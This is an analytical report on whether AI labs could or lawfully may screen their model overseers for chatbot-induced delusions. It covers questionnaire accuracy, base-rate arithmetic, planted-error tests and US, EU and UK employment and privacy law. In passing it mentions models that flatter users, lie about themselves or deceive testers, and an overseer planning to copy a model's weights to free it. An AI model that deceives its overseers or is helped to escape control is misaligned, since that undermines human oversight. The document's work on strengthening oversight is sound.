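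Delusion-proneness scales, such as the Peters et al. Delusions Inventory, are questionnaires for the general public about unusual beliefs and how much those beliefs distress or preoccupy people. They measure a tendency that many healthy people have to some degree. *Psychotic-Like Experiences*, a review of questionnaires in this area, describes another scale for the general public, the 32-item Self-Screen-Prodrome, which distinguishes psychiatric outpatients from healthy people with a specificity of 91%. But the six questions meant to separate psychosis, or a high risk of it, from other psychiatric illnesses have a specificity of only 39%, so detecting that someone is unwell is evidently far easier than identifying psychosis as the reason.

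The closest thing to a dedicated test is the Generative AI Aberrant Thoughts and Experiences Scale, which Buck and Maheux developed for their survey of young Americans. People rate their agreement with 16 statements from 1 to 5. One statement is "I've discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI", which 17.8% of the group at elevated risk of psychosis agreed with, compared with 3.6% of the others. Scores on the scale correlated at 0.40 with scores on a longer version of the PQ-16.

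That is a promising start for a research tool, but Buck and Maheux did not follow participants over time or report a sensitivity or specificity. Some of the statements would also be poorly suited to a lab. An overseer who tests models for manipulation might truthfully agree that "AI tries to read or manipulate my thoughts". Some overseers might regard the statement that AI is basically a bid by the powerful for world control as a fair political opinion, and 14.7% of even the low-risk group agreed with it.

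| Tool | People tested | Outcome it was compared with | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQ-16 | 420 Dutch young adults seeking care | High-risk interview | 87% | 87% |
| PQ-16 | 218 people in São Paulo not seeking care, mostly high scorers | High-risk interview | 87% | 54% |
| High-risk interviews | 4,819 people, almost all referred to specialist services | Psychosis within an average of 34 months | 93% | 58% |
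| Chatbot scale | 846 American chatbot users aged 18 to 25 | Score on another questionnaire | Not reported | Not reported |

Nobody appears to have validated any of these tools for detecting or predicting chatbot-linked delusions. Karthik Sarma's questionnaire on chatbot use, written for patients, is still in development.

### False alarms among 2,000 overseers

A lab might hope to develop a better test. How useful it would be depends on its positive predictive value, the share of people flagged who have the condition or will develop it. That in turn depends on the base rate, which is how common the condition is in the group:

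Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The top line is the share of everyone tested who are correctly flagged. The bottom line adds those who are flagged by mistake.

Suppose that a lab, or several labs together, tested 2,000 overseers with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, which is high compared with the tools above. There are three assumed base rates. The lowest, one case per 10,000 people a year, is Scott Alexander's rough estimate for his readers' acquaintances. The other two are ten and a hundred times higher, to allow for overseers being at greater risk.

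At one case per 1,000, two of the 2,000 overseers would develop a delusion within the year, and the test would flag an average of 1.6 of them. It would also flag 10% of the other 1,998, or about 200 people. About 0.8% of the people flagged (1.6 of 201.4) would therefore develop a delusion within the year.

| Assumed base rate (per year) | Expected cases | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Positive predictive value |
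|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 200 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 1.6 | 200 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100 | 20 | 16 | 198 | 7.5% |

Even if overseers had a hundred times the ordinary risk, more than nine in ten flags would be false alarms. If one overseer in 1,000 were a true case, the test would need a specificity of about 99.92% for half its flags to be correct. At that base rate, the PQ-16, with the accuracy it had in São Paulo, would flag about 917 of the 2,000 overseers, and fewer than two of those flagged would be true cases.

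Before taking any action, a lab could interview everyone the questionnaire flagged. If the interview were as accurate as Oliver and colleagues found, it would cut the 201 people to about 85, with 1.5 true cases among them. That is still more than 50 false alarms for each true case. This estimate is also optimistic because it assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. Someone whose odd but harmless ideas raise their questionnaire score may well worry the interviewer too.

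High-risk clinics get much better figures because their patients have already sought help or were referred by a doctor who thought something was wrong. In the studies that Oliver and colleagues pooled, 9.8% of the people interviewed became psychotic. The risk was 19.7% for those the interview flagged and 1.5% for those it cleared. A clinic can use that difference to decide whom to follow closely. The review found that these interviews were of little use in the general population.

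The same effect explains the PQ-16's success in the Netherlands, where 44% of the people it flagged were true cases, according to *Neurophysiology for Detection of High Risk for Psychosis*. The formula implies that about one in ten of those tested had the condition. If only one in 1,000 had it, an equally accurate test would be right about only 0.7% of the people it flagged. A lab's overseers have passed a job interview, so they are probably much more like the general population than like a clinic's patients.

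### Hidden symptoms and changing risks

All these calculations assume that people answer a test at work as honestly as they would in a study, but soldiers often don't. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, compared the medical records of American troops in Afghanistan with a compulsory health form they had filled in before they left. Of 465 who had received a mental health diagnosis in the previous year, only 48% said on the form that they had sought care for their mental health. The study may exaggerate the problem because it covered only troops who were deployed, which left out anyone who had disclosed a serious illness and stayed at home. Still, these soldiers withheld information that the military already had on file, whereas an employer would usually have no record to check.

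Like pilots, overseers would have a career reason to hide symptoms. The questionnaires would be easy to fake, because anyone can guess which response to a statement about secret messages would seem healthy. People who test models for a living are also unusually likely to think about what a test measures.

Someone who is fully convinced of a delusion might answer more openly, because they don't regard it as a symptom. Allan Brooks tried to tell governments about his discovery, so he would probably have reported it on a questionnaire. Someone who thought the lab was spying on them would be less forthcoming. Asking people whether their experiences upset them would not help much. A delusional spiral can be enjoyable, and in São Paulo, the PQ-16 worked worse when Loch and colleagues scored people's distress instead of counting their symptoms.

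A test at hiring also goes out of date quickly. The London patient whom Shah and Morrin describe had been unwell for only a week when he reached hospital. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”* lists poor sleep, drug use, isolation and long or late-night sessions among the likely risk factors. An overseer with none of these at hiring could have all of them two months later, just before a release. Medication can also change, as Ms. A's did before her relapse.

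This is a strong reason to prefer short, repeated checks, but repeated checks can produce many false alarms. If a check every two weeks had a specificity of 90%, it would wrongly flag about 200 of the 2,000 overseers each time. If those mistakes were random, about 94% of healthy overseers would be flagged at least once within a year. With a specificity of 99.5%, that share would be 12%.

The checks would also have fewer cases to detect, because they identify only people who are ill at the time, not everyone who will become ill that year. At one case per 1,000 people a year, the 2,000 overseers would have two delusional spirals a year. If each lasted three weeks, as Brooks's did, no overseer would be in a spiral on almost nine days out of ten.

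A lab could reduce the false alarms by comparing people with their own past answers. A lifelong belief in telepathy would then not set off an alarm every fortnight, but a week of sleeping three hours a night instead of the usual seven would. Colleagues can notice a change like that without a questionnaire. *Deployment-related mental health support*, a comparison of allied forces in Afghanistan, found no evidence that psychological questionnaires before deployment predicted who would have problems. It preferred informal watchfulness by colleagues, commanders, chaplains and medical staff who talk to people regularly.

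### When a flag leads to a conversation

An advocate of testing can accept all these numbers and propose milder consequences for the people flagged. A false alarm does much less harm if it leads to a talk with a clinician, or to fewer hours with the model, than if it leads to exclusion.

Following up would take a modest amount of time. At one case per 1,000, a clinician who spent an hour with each person flagged would need about five weeks a year and would see an average of 1.6 of the two expected cases.

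Reducing flagged overseers' hours with a model could also be worthwhile. If halving someone's hours also halves their risk, doing this for everyone would prevent one of the two expected cases. Doing it only for the 10% flagged by the assumed test would prevent 0.8 of a case and lose a tenth as much testing time. But no such test exists. With a test only as accurate as the PQ-16 was in São Paulo, the lab would be cutting the hours of nearly half its overseers, and it might as well cap everyone's.

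The best evidence for using flags this way comes from the US Army. *Effectiveness of Mental Health Screening and Coordination of In-Theater Care* compared three brigades that were screened before they went to Iraq in 2007 with three that were not. Of 10,678 soldiers screened, 819 saw a mental health professional. Only 74 were not cleared to go, and 26 of those were only delayed for a month or two while their medication was adjusted. Another 96 needed a waiver because of their medication. They all got one, saw medical staff at least monthly in Iraq, and completed their deployment.

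In the first six months, 2.9% of soldiers in the screened brigades sought care for a psychiatric disorder, compared with 13.2% in the others. But the army had not assigned brigades to screening at random, and all three screened brigades came from the same base. The gap amounts to more than 1,000 soldiers, which is more than screening had picked out for a closer look, so something other than screening probably explains part of it. The programme also looked for known illnesses and arranged treatment, and did not try to predict who would react badly to combat.

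A randomised trial by Rona, Burdett and colleagues (2017), *Post-deployment screening for mental disorders and tailored advice about help-seeking*, had a less encouraging result. The researchers asked about 10,000 British soldiers and marines who had returned from Afghanistan to complete a computer questionnaire. They then offered some platoons advice based on each person's answers, such as to see a doctor or a welfare officer, and gave the others only general advice. More than a third of those offered personal advice chose not to look at it. At follow-up 10 to 24 months later, the two groups had similar rates of PTSD, depression, anxiety and alcohol misuse, and were about equally likely to have sought help.

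The British trial is better evidence than the American comparison because it was randomised, but it tested a weaker response, since people were sent a letter recommending a doctor rather than given an appointment with one. If a lab uses flags at all, it should have a clinician contact each person flagged and arrange any care they need, instead of sending them automated advice.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) suggests questions for such a conversation. A clinician might ask whether a chatbot has confirmed beliefs that other people questioned, whether the person has made important decisions on its advice, and whether using it has led them to talk less to friends and family. For an overseer, these questions would reveal more than the usual one about how often they use a chatbot, because overseers use chatbots all day. The questions are prompts for a clinician and don't produce a score.

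False alarms would still do some harm. Loch and colleagues warn that people may face stigma and may fear a serious illness they will never have. At a lab, coworkers would also notice if someone suddenly lost half their time with the newest model. The conversation is therefore easier to defend than the automatic cut in hours. A colleague's concern or the overseer's own request could prompt it as easily as a test score.

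### Testing judgement directly

A lab could also test whether overseers are still judging models accurately, rather than whether they are ill. This avoids much of the base-rate problem, because serious mistakes in reports are presumably far more common than delusions. Suppose that 5% of reports contain a serious mistake, and that a second reviewer catches 80% of these but wrongly objects to 10% of sound reports. About 30% of the reviewer's objections would be correct, compared with 0.8% of the flags from an equally accurate test for a condition that affects one person in 1,000. A false alarm would lead to a discussion of the evidence, which is a normal part of the job.

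The review would work best if the reviewer read the transcripts and wrote down a conclusion before seeing the overseer's. Otherwise a persuasive report could mislead them both. When they disagree, the lab should not assume the overseer is wrong. A third person could decide, or the lab could run another experiment on the model.

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues suggest for detecting tired overseers, would test a person more directly. A lab could slip transcripts with known faults into an overseer's normal work and count how many the overseer caught. Suppose an overseer with sound judgement catches 90% of them and one with impaired judgement catches 60%. If the lab planted 20 and investigated anyone who caught 14 or fewer, it would identify about 87% of impaired overseers and wrongly flag about 1% of the others. These catch rates are assumptions, but if they are roughly right,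 a lab would need a fairly large number of planted errors. Planting 20 at two per working day would take two weeks, which is most of the time Brooks's spiral lasted.

The kind of errors planted matters as much as the number. Faulty calculations would mostly identify overseers who are tired, so the test should also include transcripts in which a model flatters the user, lies about its own abilities or claims a special bond. An overseer who catches the arithmetic mistakes but excuses every lie the model tells about itself may have a blind spot about that model, whatever the cause. Overseers might learn to recognise planted transcripts, so the lab would have to keep writing new ones.

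The lab could also test how a candidate reacts to flattery from a chatbot. The candidate would rate a weak scientific idea, discuss it for an hour with a deliberately sycophantic model, and rate it again. This would measure susceptibility more directly than any questionnaire. But one supervised hour is very different from three weeks alone with a chatbot, and the lab would have to follow candidates for years to learn whether the result predicted anything. It would also have to tell candidates about the flattery afterwards, so the test would work properly only once on each person.

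None of these methods would catch an overseer who kept writing accurate reports while privately planning to set the model free. A reviewer who saw only the reports would not learn of the plan, though a friend or colleague might by talking to the overseer.

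## Privacy, disability law and the risk of misuse

Whether a lab may test its overseers depends mainly on when it does so and what prompted the test. The most important US law is the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces its employment rules. According to the EEOC's *Questions and Answers*, these rules apply to private employers with at least 15 employees and limit the medical questions they may ask any employee, with or without a disability. Courts consult the agency's guidance on medical tests but don't have to follow it, and the guidance predates a broader definition of disability that took effect in 2009.

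A hypothetical lab in San Francisco employs 200 overseers and is hiring more. The federal rules on medical questions and exams change as a candidate becomes an employee.

| Stage | Federal rule | What the lab could do |
|---|---|---|
| Before a job offer | No medical questions or exams | Test how well candidates do the work |
| After a conditional offer | Any exam, if everyone entering the same job category takes it | Ask about a candidate's own psychiatric history |
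| During employment | Only if "job-related and consistent with business necessity" | Examine an overseer when there is objective evidence of a problem |

### Before a job offer

At the first stage, the lab may not ask candidates medical questions, even if they are relevant to the job. Under the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance* (1995), it also may not ask a candidate's friends or former employers those questions. It may ask whether candidates have used illegal drugs in the past six months, because casual use is not a disability, but it may not ask which prescription drugs they take. So it could have found out about the London patient's cocaine use, but not about Ms. A's use of methylphenidate.

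Psychological tests are lawful at this stage only if they are not medical. A test of honesty, tastes or habits is usually acceptable, but one that helps to identify a mental disorder is not.

The leading case on the difference is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center* (2005), decided by the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. Rent-A-Center, a furniture and appliance rental chain, gave employees who wanted promotion a set of tests that included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). Employees had to mark statements such as "My soul sometimes leaves my body" as true or false. The company would not consider anyone for promotion who had more than 12 "weighted deviations" across the set.

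Rent-A-Center argued that it had used the MMPI only to measure personality, and that no psychologist had interpreted the answers. The judges still found that the test was a medical exam, because its designers meant it at least in part to reveal mental illness. Someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably get a high paranoia score and lose the promotion, no matter how the company scored the test.

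By this reasoning, the PQ-16 would be a medical exam, and so would the scale used to ask young Americans whether they have discovered secret truths through AI. But the law is not settled nationwide. MTTLR's *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008) describes a split between the Seventh and Eighth Circuits, and neither court's decisions bind federal courts in California.

The rule also covers people who already work at the lab, because the EEOC's *Enforcement Guidance on Disability-Related Inquiries and Medical Examinations of Employees* (2000) treats an employee who applies for a different job with the same employer as an applicant. If a software engineer at the lab applied to join the red team, the lab would have to offer them the job before giving them the PQ-16.

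A test given before a job offer, of how candidates react to an hour with a flattering chatbot, would have a better chance of being lawful because it resembles a sample of the work and reviewers could score it on whether the candidate noticed the model's mistakes. If a psychologist scored the same hour for signs of delusional thinking, it would become a medical exam.

### After an offer

Once the lab has made an offer, federal law lets it ask about a candidate's general mental health and past illnesses, even if the questions are unrelated to the job. It must ask everyone entering the same job category the same questions, though it can follow up on a relevant answer. The offer must also be real, meaning the lab has already considered all the non-medical information it could reasonably obtain.

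It is much harder for the lab to act on what it learns. If it withdraws an offer because of a disability, it must show that its reason was job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the reason was safety, it must show that the candidate would be a direct threat. The lab could easily learn that a candidate has bipolar disorder but have no lawful way to use that information.

California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, is stricter than federal law. Its Fair Employment and Housing Act requires an exam given after a job offer to be job-related and consistent with business necessity. A general psychiatric questionnaire that federal law would permit could therefore be illegal in California.

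At every stage, a lab's screen would have to leave out family history, one of the main known risk factors for psychosis. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 treats illness in a relative as genetic information and generally bars employers from asking about it. Employers may not use it in employment decisions at all, and they must tell the doctors who examine candidates not to collect it. The act has a few exceptions, such as for remarks a manager overhears and for voluntary health services, but none for dangerous jobs. A clinician who treats an overseer in a voluntary, confidential service could ask about family history with written consent.

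If the lab pays an outside firm for a background check on a candidate's character, California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies. According to Just Security, the lab must disclose in writing what the inquiry covers, get written permission, and let the candidate request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the person it concerns.

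Just Security suggests that the federal government could keep such information and give labs only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's procedures for certain AI jobs. Hiding the report from the candidate makes some sense when screening for spies but very little when screening for illness, because a candidate who can read it can correct a false account of a breakdown.

### Checking overseers already in the job

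For people already in the job, "business necessity" usually means that the employer reasonably believes, based on objective evidence, that a medical condition will impair a particular employee's ability to do the essential parts of the job or make that employee a direct threat.

Impaired oversight could meet the first condition fairly easily, because judging models accurately is the essential part of an evaluator's job. Suppose a reviewer finds that an evaluator's last three reports contradict the transcripts, and the evaluator explains that the model has been sending them private instructions. The lab could probably require an exam without proving that the mistakes would lead to disaster. If the reports were wrong but nothing suggested illness, the lab would have to treat the errors as a performance problem.

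An employer may not send an employee to a doctor because of gossip alone. In one of the EEOC's examples, an employee named Kim takes extra leave after her mother's death, and a colleague repeats a rumour that she was treated for depression and is now threatening people. Her employer may not send her to a doctor, because neither her manager nor her other coworkers have seen any sign of this.

Employers have more freedom to require psychological exams when the work is dangerous. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, upheld a police department's order for an officer with a past head injury to take one after several emotional incidents. The court did not require the department to wait until his work got worse. But the department had specific incidents, whereas a lab would have none for most of its 200 overseers.

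An employer that demands an exam without good grounds can owe back pay even if the employee is healthy. In *Nawara v. Cook County* (2025), a jail officer had heated arguments with several colleagues, and his employer refused to let him return to work until he took a fitness exam. He resisted for months, went unpaid for part of that time, then took the exam and passed. A jury found the demand illegal. The Seventh Circuit ruled that the demand counted as disability discrimination, even though he had never claimed to have a disability, and that he could recover back pay.

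### Would a deluded overseer be a "direct threat"?

A direct threat is a significant risk of substantial harm to someone's health or safety that reasonable changes to the job can't remove or sufficiently reduce. The regulations, in LSU Law's *The ADA and its administrative regulations* (1991), list four factors: how long the risk would last, how severe the harm could be, how likely it is, and how soon it might happen. The employer must assess what the individual can safely do now.

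The lab's best argument is the severity of the potential harm. If one person could release a dangerous model, many people might be hurt. Losing valuable model weights would not be enough by itself, because the standard concerns health and safety rather than property.

Under the EEOC's 1997 guidance on psychiatric disabilities, a direct threat must pose "a high, and not just a slightly increased, risk". A screening flag would fall far short of this, because the great majority of flags would be false alarms and only some of the real delusions would endanger anyone. A history of psychiatric illness or treatment doesn't make someone a direct threat either, and the employer has to identify the specific behaviour that would.

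If an overseer said they planned to copy a model's weights to free it, and had the access to do so, the lab would have a strong case for excluding them. Even then, it would have to consider whether removing their access, or moving them to work without model contact, would be enough. The law thus favours changing the job before excluding the person, much as the nuclear programme does. It also presents few obstacles to capping everyone's hours with a model, since a cap requires no medical information.

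### Routine exams

Advocates of screening want regular checks on overseers who show no sign of trouble. The EEOC allows such checks only in limited circumstances, chiefly for jobs that affect public safety, and requires them to address a specific concern about the work. A fire department can give firefighters an annual heart test, but a police department can't routinely test its officers for HIV, because having HIV would not by itself make an officer dangerous.

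EEOC lawyers have read the public-safety exception narrowly. In an *Informal Discussion Letter* (2008), which is not an official opinion, they told a city that its bus drivers did not "fit squarely" within the exception, although the drivers carried more than 12 million passengers a year. A bus crash would do less harm than an airline crash, and bus drivers, unlike police officers, are not employed mainly to protect the public from outside dangers. EEOC lawyers took a similar view of certain diving, aviation and maritime jobs at a federal agency in another *Informal Discussion Letter* (2007).

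A lab could argue that some overseers fit the exception better than bus drivers do. A bad release might hurt more people than a crash, and an evaluator who looks for weapons risks is there to protect the public. But an evaluator's mistake usually has to pass through several other people before it can hurt anyone, whereas a pilot's can kill within seconds. The lab's argument would be strongest for someone who can single-handedly disable a model's safeguards, and weak for someone who reads old chat logs. No court appears to have decided the question. Even in the strongest case, the lab would have to show that its exam addresses the danger, which would be difficult with a questionnaire that nobody has validated for the purpose.

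Congress or a federal regulator could change this by requiring the exams. The ADA lets employers give medical exams that another federal law requires, such as those for interstate truck drivers, and federal regulations also require the nuclear programme. The White House's offer to help willing AI companies with vetting doesn't require exams, so it would not give a lab the same protection.

The lawyers who wrote to the city also listed alternatives to examining every driver. The city could offer voluntary health checks and ask drivers to certify periodically that they could do the job safely. A lab could ask overseers for the same certification, but someone fully convinced of a delusion would sign it in good faith. A manager may also lawfully ask an overseer who looks exhausted whether they are all right, which is probably more useful.

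A confidential counselling service fits the law well. Under the EEOC's guidance, a counsellor may ask employees about their health if the counsellor doesn't act for the employer, must not share what they learn with decision makers, and has no power over anyone's job. The emergency rule proposed earlier, under which a clinic would tell the lab to suspend a dangerous overseer's access, may conflict with the last two conditions. A lab that wanted such a rule would need legal advice, and should at least get each person's written agreement to the rule before their first appointment.

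### Europe and the United Kingdom

If the lab opened an office in Dublin, it would also have to follow the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Answers to a psychiatric questionnaire are health data, and an automated assessment that an employee is deluded very probably is too.

Consent is seldom a safe basis for screening employees, because they may feel unable to refuse. A more promising exception covers occupational medicine and assessing fitness for work, provided that the people who handle the data have a duty of secrecy. An outside clinician who told the lab only whether the overseer was fit would suit this exception best. The lab would still have to show that it needed the data, which would be hard for a test that mostly produces false alarms.

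Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned using AI to infer people's emotions at work. The act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice, and the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 apply that definition to the ban. In the Commission's view, the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not analysing the content of what they write. Software that searched an overseer's chats for signs of mental illness would therefore probably be outside the ban, but software that analysed their voice for signs of mania might not be. The ban might also not cover detecting delusions, because they are beliefs rather than emotions, although software that looked for them might well measure elation or fear in the process.

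The ban has an exception for medical and safety reasons, which the Commission reads narrowly. Under its guidelines, for example, the exception would not cover a system for detecting burnout or depression at work. The guidelines also limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so a lab could not rely on the exception merely to prevent the theft of a model. They are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could disagree with them.

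Chat analysis that falls outside the ban must still comply with the GDPR. The AI Act also classes systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight and telling workers that the system is in use.

In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 generally bars employers from asking about health before they make a job offer. There are exceptions for abilities intrinsic to the work and for national security vetting, which might matter for government evaluators. After the offer, an employer who treats someone unfavourably because of something connected with their disability must show that this was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. To count as a disability, a condition must usually have lasted at least 12 months or be likely to, so a single three-week delusional episode might not qualify unless it was likely to recur. Britain has also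 kept its own version of the GDPR, with similar rules on health data.

### Reading staff chats

A lab could try to avoid exams by monitoring overseers' conversations with models. It may already keep logs of these conversations for security and export-control reasons, and it could run classifiers on them like the ones Steven Adler applied to Allan Brooks's conversation.

Such a system could probably detect a delusional spiral as obvious as Brooks's. It could count messages and flag sessions at three in the morning or an overseer who kept asking a model whether they were delusional. Its main weakness is that a red-teamer pretending to be deluded would write much the same text as someone who was. The system would also miss anything an overseer said to a public chatbot at home.

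The EEOC defines a medical exam as a procedure or test that seeks information about someone's physical or mental impairments or health, and a program built to find delusions seeks such information. On this reading, the lab would be examining every overseer all day without evidence about any of them. Calling the program a security tool might not solve the legal problem, because the judges in *Karraker* considered the test's design and its effect on people with disorders, as well as the company's stated purpose.

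Constangy's *Don't use AI to get around the ADA!* discusses software that predicts from executives' speech whether they will develop dementia. Robin Shea, the employment lawyer who wrote it, expects the EEOC to treat such software as a medical exam. She adds that employers generally can't act on a fear that someone might become ill, and that an unjustified test breaks the law even if the employer never uses the result. The same three objections would apply to a program that predicted which overseers would become deluded.

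Chat logs also contain far more than a lab needs for screening. People ask chatbots about pregnancy, debts, divorce, and whether they should worry about a mother with schizophrenia. An overseer might use one to draft a complaint about a manager or a letter to a regulator. A lab that searched them for signs of mental illness would come across all of this, and anyone it later dismissed could reasonably ask whether something else in the logs was the reason.

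Screening could do more harm by making overseers less candid than by reducing their privacy. Overseers who knew that software was checking their conversations for signs of delusion would have good reason to avoid strange hypotheses and to move conversations that might look suspect to a personal account, where colleagues couldn't see them. The lab would lose some of its best tests and learn less about the people it was worried about.

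Limited records are easier to defend. The lab could enforce its exposure limits using only login and logout times, without reading any messages. When a colleague has to read a transcript to check a report, the lab could forbid sharing the transcript for a health assessment unless it contained a serious and specific threat. Under the GDPR, the lab would need a new legal justification before anyone used logs collected for export control to look for illness.

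### People a screen could wrongly exclude

A cautious lab might reject anyone with a history of bipolar disorder because mania appears in many published cases, but this would exclude people who have been well for years. SHRM, the American association for human resources staff, notes that bipolar disorder counts as a disability under the ADA even when treatment has stabilised it. Someone who recognises the early signs of an episode and has a doctor to call may be safer around a persuasive model than a colleague who has never had to think about their own risk.

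Screening would draw attention to people with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) because many take stimulants, a suspected risk factor. Employers generally can't ask all their staff about prescriptions. As the EEOC pointed out in its 2007 letter, needing medication to do a job is not evidence of danger.

Autistic overseers could fail a different kind of check, the interview, because an interviewer might mistake an intense interest in one subject, a flat voice or a dislike of small talk for withdrawal or odd thinking. The EEOC gives the example of a warehouse worker with a psychiatric disability who becomes dishevelled and curt with colleagues while still doing his job well. His employer may not discipline him under its dress and courtesy rules, because neither his appearance nor his courtesy matters to his work. A lab that treated an overseer's unusual manner as a warning sign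 would make a similar mistake.

Religious belief can also raise a score. A candidate who believes that the soul survives the body, or that God answers prayers, might agree with statements that psychologists wrote to detect psychosis. The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion excludes beliefs that are ordinary in a person's religion or culture, but a questionnaire gives candidates no chance to explain what they meant. Federal civil rights law bars religious discrimination, so a lab that rejected such candidates could face a second kind of claim.

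US law gives less protection to people who take machine consciousness seriously, unless the belief is part of a religion or plays a similar role in their lives. British law also protects serious philosophical beliefs, and tribunals have accepted ethical veganism and a belief in the moral importance of climate change. A belief that some AI systems might deserve moral consideration could plausibly qualify, though no tribunal seems to have ruled on it. Excluding these people would also distort a lab's research into whether its models have feelings, because the lab would have selected staff who think the answer is no.

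Disability law might help vulnerable workers more by requiring employers to adjust their jobs than by protecting them from rejection. HRD's *AI psychosis prompts calls for workplace accommodations* reports that Brooks and his employment lawyer, Randy Ai, want such adjustments for people prone to chatbot-induced delusion. Ai argues that "AI psychosis" should count as a disability under Ontario's Human Rights Code, and that a worker in Brooks's position should be able to do the job without AI. Ai concedes that the law doesn't recognise it yet and knows of no lawsuit that has made the argument.

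An overseer can't avoid models entirely, but could ask to skip night sessions, work with a regular partner, or move from live testing to reading transcripts. People will ask for such changes only if they don't expect to lose their job for asking, which is another reason not to screen them out.

### Using a diagnosis against a critic

Managers could use even a well-designed screen to discredit someone who causes them trouble. In a well-documented recent case from aviation, Karlene Petitt, a pilot at Delta Air Lines, gave managers a 43-page report on safety problems, including pilot fatigue and poor training. Delta then grounded her and sent her to a company doctor, who diagnosed bipolar disorder. According to the Star Tribune's *Labor Dept. judge rules Delta retaliated against whistleblower pilot* (2020), she turned out not to have it, and she returned to flying after nearly two years on paid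 leave.

A Labor Department judge found that Delta had "weaponized" the psychiatric evaluation (AVweb's *Tribunal Rules Delta 'Retaliated' Against Pilot For Safety Report*). The judge awarded Petitt $500,000 and ordered the airline to publish the ruling to its pilots. Delta denied retaliating against her and appealed, but later dropped the appeal, calling that a "business decision" (AVweb's *Delta Abandons Appeal Of Pilot Suspension Award*).

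The judge considered such evaluations valuable but said an airline must not use them to get "blind compliance". Delta had a legitimate safety process, a qualified doctor and a policy of paid leave, but these didn't protect Petitt.

Police forces and courts have made similar mistakes. In 2009, New York police officers took a colleague, Adrian Schoolcraft, from his home to a hospital, where he spent six days in a psychiatric ward. He had accused his precinct of manipulating crime figures, and an internal police investigation later supported much of what he said. In Germany, a court committed Gustl Mollath to a secure psychiatric hospital in 2006, after experts diagnosed him with a paranoid personality disorder. He had also faced assault charges, so the case was not only about his beliefs. But some of his supposed delusions, about money laundering at a large bank, later proved true.

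Psychologists use the term "Martha Mitchell effect" for mistaking a true claim for a delusion. It is named after the wife of Richard Nixon's attorney general, whose true claims about Watergate many people dismissed as delusions. Overseers are unusually exposed to this error, because a correct warning that a model is deceiving its testers can sound paranoid.

The loose use of "AI psychosis" adds to the risk of misuse, since a manager could apply the term to an overseer who trusted a model too much or just as easily to one who was convinced it was dangerous.

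American law offers some protection. The watchdog group POGO noted while Petitt's case was pending that an airline may refer a pilot for evaluation for good reason, but not in reprisal for whistleblowing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger to the public. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. But these laws mostly help people after the damage is done, and Petitt's dispute took six years. In that time, a developer could release a model that an overseer had warned about and replace it several times.

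### What safeguards could do

Advocates of screening can reply that employers misuse many necessary powers, and that good rules can limit the abuse. Such rules would restrict exams to a few posts, use independent clinicians, keep managers out of the process and let overseers appeal. These safeguards would help, but the precedents suggest that each needs to be spelled out in more detail than this.

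Limiting exams to people who could cause serious harm on their own makes the exams easier to justify in law and means fewer people can be intimidated with them. But the people still subject to exams are often the best placed to stop a bad release, so a manager under pressure would still have a motive to question their health.

Independence should begin with the referral. In Petitt's case, Steve Dickson, the Delta executive who decided to send her for evaluation, had met her beforehand. A lab should bar referrals from anyone whose work the overseer has criticised or who stands to gain from the release in question. Whoever makes the referral should have to write down what the overseer said or did, with dates, and give the overseer a copy.

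The overseer and the lab could choose the clinician together from an outside panel, so that no doctor depended on the lab for work. The EEOC advises employers to be cautious about relying only on their own doctor when the employee's doctor disagrees. The clinician would also need a technical adviser from outside the lab who could read the transcripts and check whether an overseer's belief about a model was true before anyone called it delusional.

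Under the certification scheme, managers would learn only about a person's fitness for work, which is close to what the ADA already requires. Employers may tell supervisors about necessary restrictions on someone's work, but must keep medical records in a separate file.

An appeal would have to be quick to be useful. The nuclear programme gives workers 20 working days just to ask for a review, and a lab could release a model in that time. A hearing within a week would be better, with the lab bearing the burden of proof.

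The hardest case is an overseer who has reported a serious fault in a model and also seems to be ill. If the lab waits for a full inquiry, someone dangerous may keep their access, but if it acts at once, it may silence a correct warning. The certification scheme would already require moving the overseer to other work that day and keeping the warning open. The lab should also delay the model's release until an outside reviewer has tested the reported fault, so that a manager could not speed up the release by calling a critic deluded.
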